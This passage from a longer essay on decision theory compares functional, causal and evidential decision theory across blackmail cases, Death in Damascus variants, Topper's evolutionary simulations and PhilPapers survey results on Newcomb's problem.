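People who agree that a problem is fair can still disagree about from what point to count utility. Bomb is fair if the predictor responds only to what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, but taking Left is best only if we count utility from before the prediction.

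In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski judges decision theories by expected utility calculated before the agent makes her observation. By that standard, he says, updateless decision theory is straightforwardly optimal for problems with one player and no uncertainty about logic. That is true, but an updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility by her prior, so she could hardly fail a test that uses the same prior.

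CDT and EDT also do best by their own standards. The next table assumes that the blackmailers occasionally make mistakes, so each letter reaches some people who would pay and some who would refuse.

| What one counts | Twin dilemma | XOR blackmail | Mechanical blackmail | Theory favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result of a policy, before any letter | Cooperate | Refuse | Refuse | FDT |
| Average result among people who have seen what the agent has seen | Cooperate | Pay | Pay | EDT |
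| What an act adds, with everything it doesn't cause held fixed | Defect | Refuse | Pay | CDT |

Which theory does best in these cases therefore depends on whether we judge them from before or after the letter arrives. FDT does best from before, but an EDT agent who has already received the letter can ask why she should judge them that way. Yudkowsky and Soares try to give her a reason with their arguments about precommitment and the value of information. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs gives her a reason to judge from after the letter arrives, at least when she is certain of the outcome of each act.

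Timing makes no difference in the twin dilemma because the agent observes nothing before she chooses. FDT does better than CDT there only if she should treat her twin's move as varying with her own when she compares her options. To do better than both rivals, FDT needs its account of dependence as well as its rule for observations.

### Death in Damascus and two sequels

Levinstein and Soares look for cases in which CDT's recommendation seems wrong even to people who would take both boxes. In their version of Death in Damascus, a man who values his life at $1,000 can stay in Damascus for free or flee to Aleppo for $1. Death predicts perfectly and has already chosen a city.

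Suppose the man is 90% sure he will stay, and so 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But James Joyce argues that he shouldn't act on these figures yet. Because fleeing now looks better, the man becomes more likely to flee, which is evidence that Death is in Aleppo. He should revise his probabilities and recalculate until the results stop changing. This happens when he is 50.05% sure he will stay. Each option is then worth $499.50, and Joyce permits either.

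Levinstein and Soares object that CDT thereby allows the man to pay $1 to flee when he knows he will die anyway. The causal theorist Frank Arntzenius, who describes deliberation similarly, avoids this result by taking CDT to settle only what the man should believe when he finishes deliberating. But then CDT doesn't tell him what to do. An FDT agent stays, because if his decision function's output were "flee", Death would be in Aleppo and he would have wasted $1.

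In Arif Ahmed's Random Coin, an agent who follows CDT loses much more. Fleeing is now free, and a stranger offers to sell the man a coin for $1. Death can predict whether he will buy the coin, but not how it will land. If the man buys it and uses it to choose his city, he has a 50% chance of surviving. Otherwise, he will certainly die.

CDT recommends not buying the coin. Let *p* be the probability that Death is in Damascus:

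Stay: (1 − *p*) × $1,000

Flee: *p* × $1,000

Buy the coin: 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499

The first two values add up to $1,000, so one of them is always at least $500. The man would refuse the coin even if it cost one cent. EDT and FDT agents buy it, because they expect to get nothing otherwise.

A causal theorist can reply that a man who refuses the coin and dies in Damascus would have survived in Aleppo. Levinstein and Soares call this cold comfort, because he knew he would die without the coin. They allow in a note that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin. Such a version is possible because neither city dominates buying the coin. Each city is worth nothing if Death is there, while the coin is worth $499 wherever Death is.

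Their own sequel, Death on Olympus, is meant to apply to every standard version of CDT. The man can now go to either city for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If he dies there, he gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him, so he ends up $500 ahead. If he climbs and survives, he is $1 worse off than if he had died in a city.

| Man goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
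|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities dominate Olympus if Death's location is held fixed. A CDT agent therefore goes to a city, where Death is waiting, and gets nothing. EDT and FDT agents climb Olympus and get $500.

A causal theorist can say that the climber has made a mistake by her own standards. Once she knows she will climb, she knows that Death is on Olympus and that she would get $1,000 in either city. But a man who goes to Damascus has a similar regret, because he knows he would have survived in Aleppo.

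Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has already accepted that a dominated option can make people richer, so Death on Olympus gives him little new reason to abandon CDT. Random Coin is harder for him to answer, because he can't say that a single city dominates the coin, and he has to rely on valuing at $500 an option he knows will get him nothing. Neither case favours FDT over EDT.

### Can a simulation settle it?

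In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to test the theories by having agents that follow them compete in simulated populations. His main experiment used a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 7 points each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1.

The population began with 10,000 agents, divided equally into CDT agents (who always defect), unconditional cooperators and FDT agents. In each generation, the program paired agents at random 100 times. Before playing, each agent received a signal of its partner's type that was right 90% of the time. The program then copied 1% of the agents and removed another 1%. High scorers were more likely to be copied, and low scorers were more likely to be removed. The program also changed 0.1% of the population to random types.

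With these payoffs, an FDT agent cooperates only if the signal identifies its partner as another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8 points per game, CDT agents 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. FDT agents came to dominate the population, even when 90% of it began as CDT agents. In that case, however, they did so only because random changes of type kept adding FDT agents. Without those changes, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one.

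The signal has to be fairly accurate for FDT agents to win. At 60% accuracy or below, they always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win at about 65%. Given the payoffs, when the unconditional cooperators have died out and the population is half FDT agents and half CDT agents, an FDT agent that sees the FDT signal gains by cooperating only if the signal is more than about 64% accurate.

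Topper built this ability to recognise other agents into the experiment, and no agent could fake a signal. Suppose one type sent the FDT signal 90% of the time but always defected. It would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points against FDT agents, who average only 6.7 against each other. These mimics would spread until FDT agents had reason to distrust the signal. The experiment therefore shows that agents do well if they can reliably recognise others who will cooperate with them. An agent that followed the same rule without using FDT would have done equally well.

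Topper points out that CDT agents receive the same signals but ignore the correlation between their own choice and their partner's. He also concedes that his design has an odd result, in that an agent still defects if the signal wrongly identifies its partner as another type, even when the whole population follows FDT.

In a second experiment, 3,000 agents faced Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The large prize was 10,000 points, the small one was 1,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. An FDT agent's expected score was 9,910 and a CDT agent's was 1,100, so FDT agents soon took over, even when everyone began as a CDT agent. Topper wanted to settle the question "empirically" instead of by philosophical argument, but causal theorists already accept that one-boxers end up richer. Selection in the simulation depends on the average results of everyone who enters the problem,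 which is the standard by which FDT does best.

The third experiment used a guessing game in which each player picked a number from 0 to 100, trying to guess two-thirds of the average. Topper divided the players equally into FDT agents, CDT agents and players who guessed at random. In the first round, CDT agents guessed 23.68 and FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly two-thirds of the average. FDT agents eventually made up 78% of the population and CDT agents 22%.

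However, Topper had his CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their predictions. CDT does not require this, and he accepts that it makes their behaviour "rather shallow". If CDT agents predicted everyone's guesses accurately, both types would guess 20 in the first round and be right. FDT's advantage here comes from its rivals' false beliefs, and the claim about fair problems excludes cases with such beliefs.

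### Other theories that take one box

Some philosophers reach several of FDT's verdicts without asking what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. Schwarz groups FDT with Christopher Meacham's cohesive theory, under which an agent acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, and with Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory. He says such theories recommend the acts that successful agents are disposed to perform.

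The cohesive theory agrees with FDT about both kinds of blackmail, because before any letter came, an agent would want to bind herself to refuse. Whether it agrees about the twin dilemma depends on how she judges commitments. She has no reason to bind herself to cooperate with a twin who already exists and can't learn of the commitment if she judges it by what it causes, but she does if she judges it by what it is evidence of. FDT recommends cooperating with an exact twin regardless of when the twin came into existence.

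Wolfgang Spohn's view is closer to CDT, since he builds the agent's decision situation into her causal model. Levinstein and Soares say his is the only version of CDT that might permit climbing Olympus. According to Schwarz, Spohn also thinks people should bind themselves in advance to take one box, even if they don't know they will ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz answers with Newcomb's Revenge, arguing that people can't tell whether this commitment would help or hurt them unless they know which of the two problems they are more likely to face.

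A CDT agent that can rewrite itself can also get much of what FDT promises by turning itself into a one-boxer before a predictor studies it. Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents could do this. But he argues that when such an agent later takes one box, it is carrying out its plan like an automaton rather than making a rational decision. That distinction matters for a theory of rational choice, but it doesn't change how much money the agent gets.

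A CDT agent that rewrites itself doesn't become an FDT agent, however. It will still take both boxes if the predictor studied it before the change. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, an FDT agent never has a reason to switch to another theory in a fair problem.

A CDT agent can use an ordinary causal graph to work out the benefits of rewriting itself. Unlike an FDT agent, it doesn't need a theory of what would follow if something logically impossible were true, or of when two systems compute the same function. If the agent can change itself easily and does so early, FDT has an advantage only in cases involving predictions made before the change or twins that already existed.

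### What philosophers think

PhilPapers last asked philosophers about Newcomb's problem in 2020, in a survey that put 100 questions to around 2,000 of them. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the survey in full in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. More philosophers favoured taking two boxes than one, and the margin was much wider among decision theorists. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* also gives figures for 470 philosophers at departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey. Of these, 43% favoured two boxes and 28% favoured one.

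The headline percentages from 2009 and 2020 aren't directly comparable, because the 2009 survey gave people fewer ways to endorse a combination of answers. PhilPeople, which hosts the results, therefore compares the two years using only people who chose a single answer.

These figures don't measure support for FDT, since EDT also recommends one box and some people favour one box without accepting either theory. Schwarz describes an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers were evidential decision theorists. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes were transparent, which EDT rejects. They argued that committing to one box would make the million more likely to be there. One class is weak evidence, but it suggests that the idea behind FDT appeals to people who have never studied the theory.

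Academic decision theorists have mostly ignored or rejected FDT. In 2019, MacAskill wrote that many people in the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong, took it very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had said little about it in public. He thought part of the difference was that academics usually ask which acts are rational and say less about what kind of agent to become. He praised the rationality community for taking up the second question, but he thought FDT was the wrong answer. Demski replied that FDT's vagueness was partly deliberate, because its authors intended the name to cover a family of similar theories.

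In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog wrote that the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT is "literally zero". He had first counted one, Levinstein, who wrote a defence of the theory with Soares, but then added a correction saying that Levinstein doesn't accept it either. Bentham's Bulldog is a hostile critic and didn't conduct a survey, so his count may be too low.
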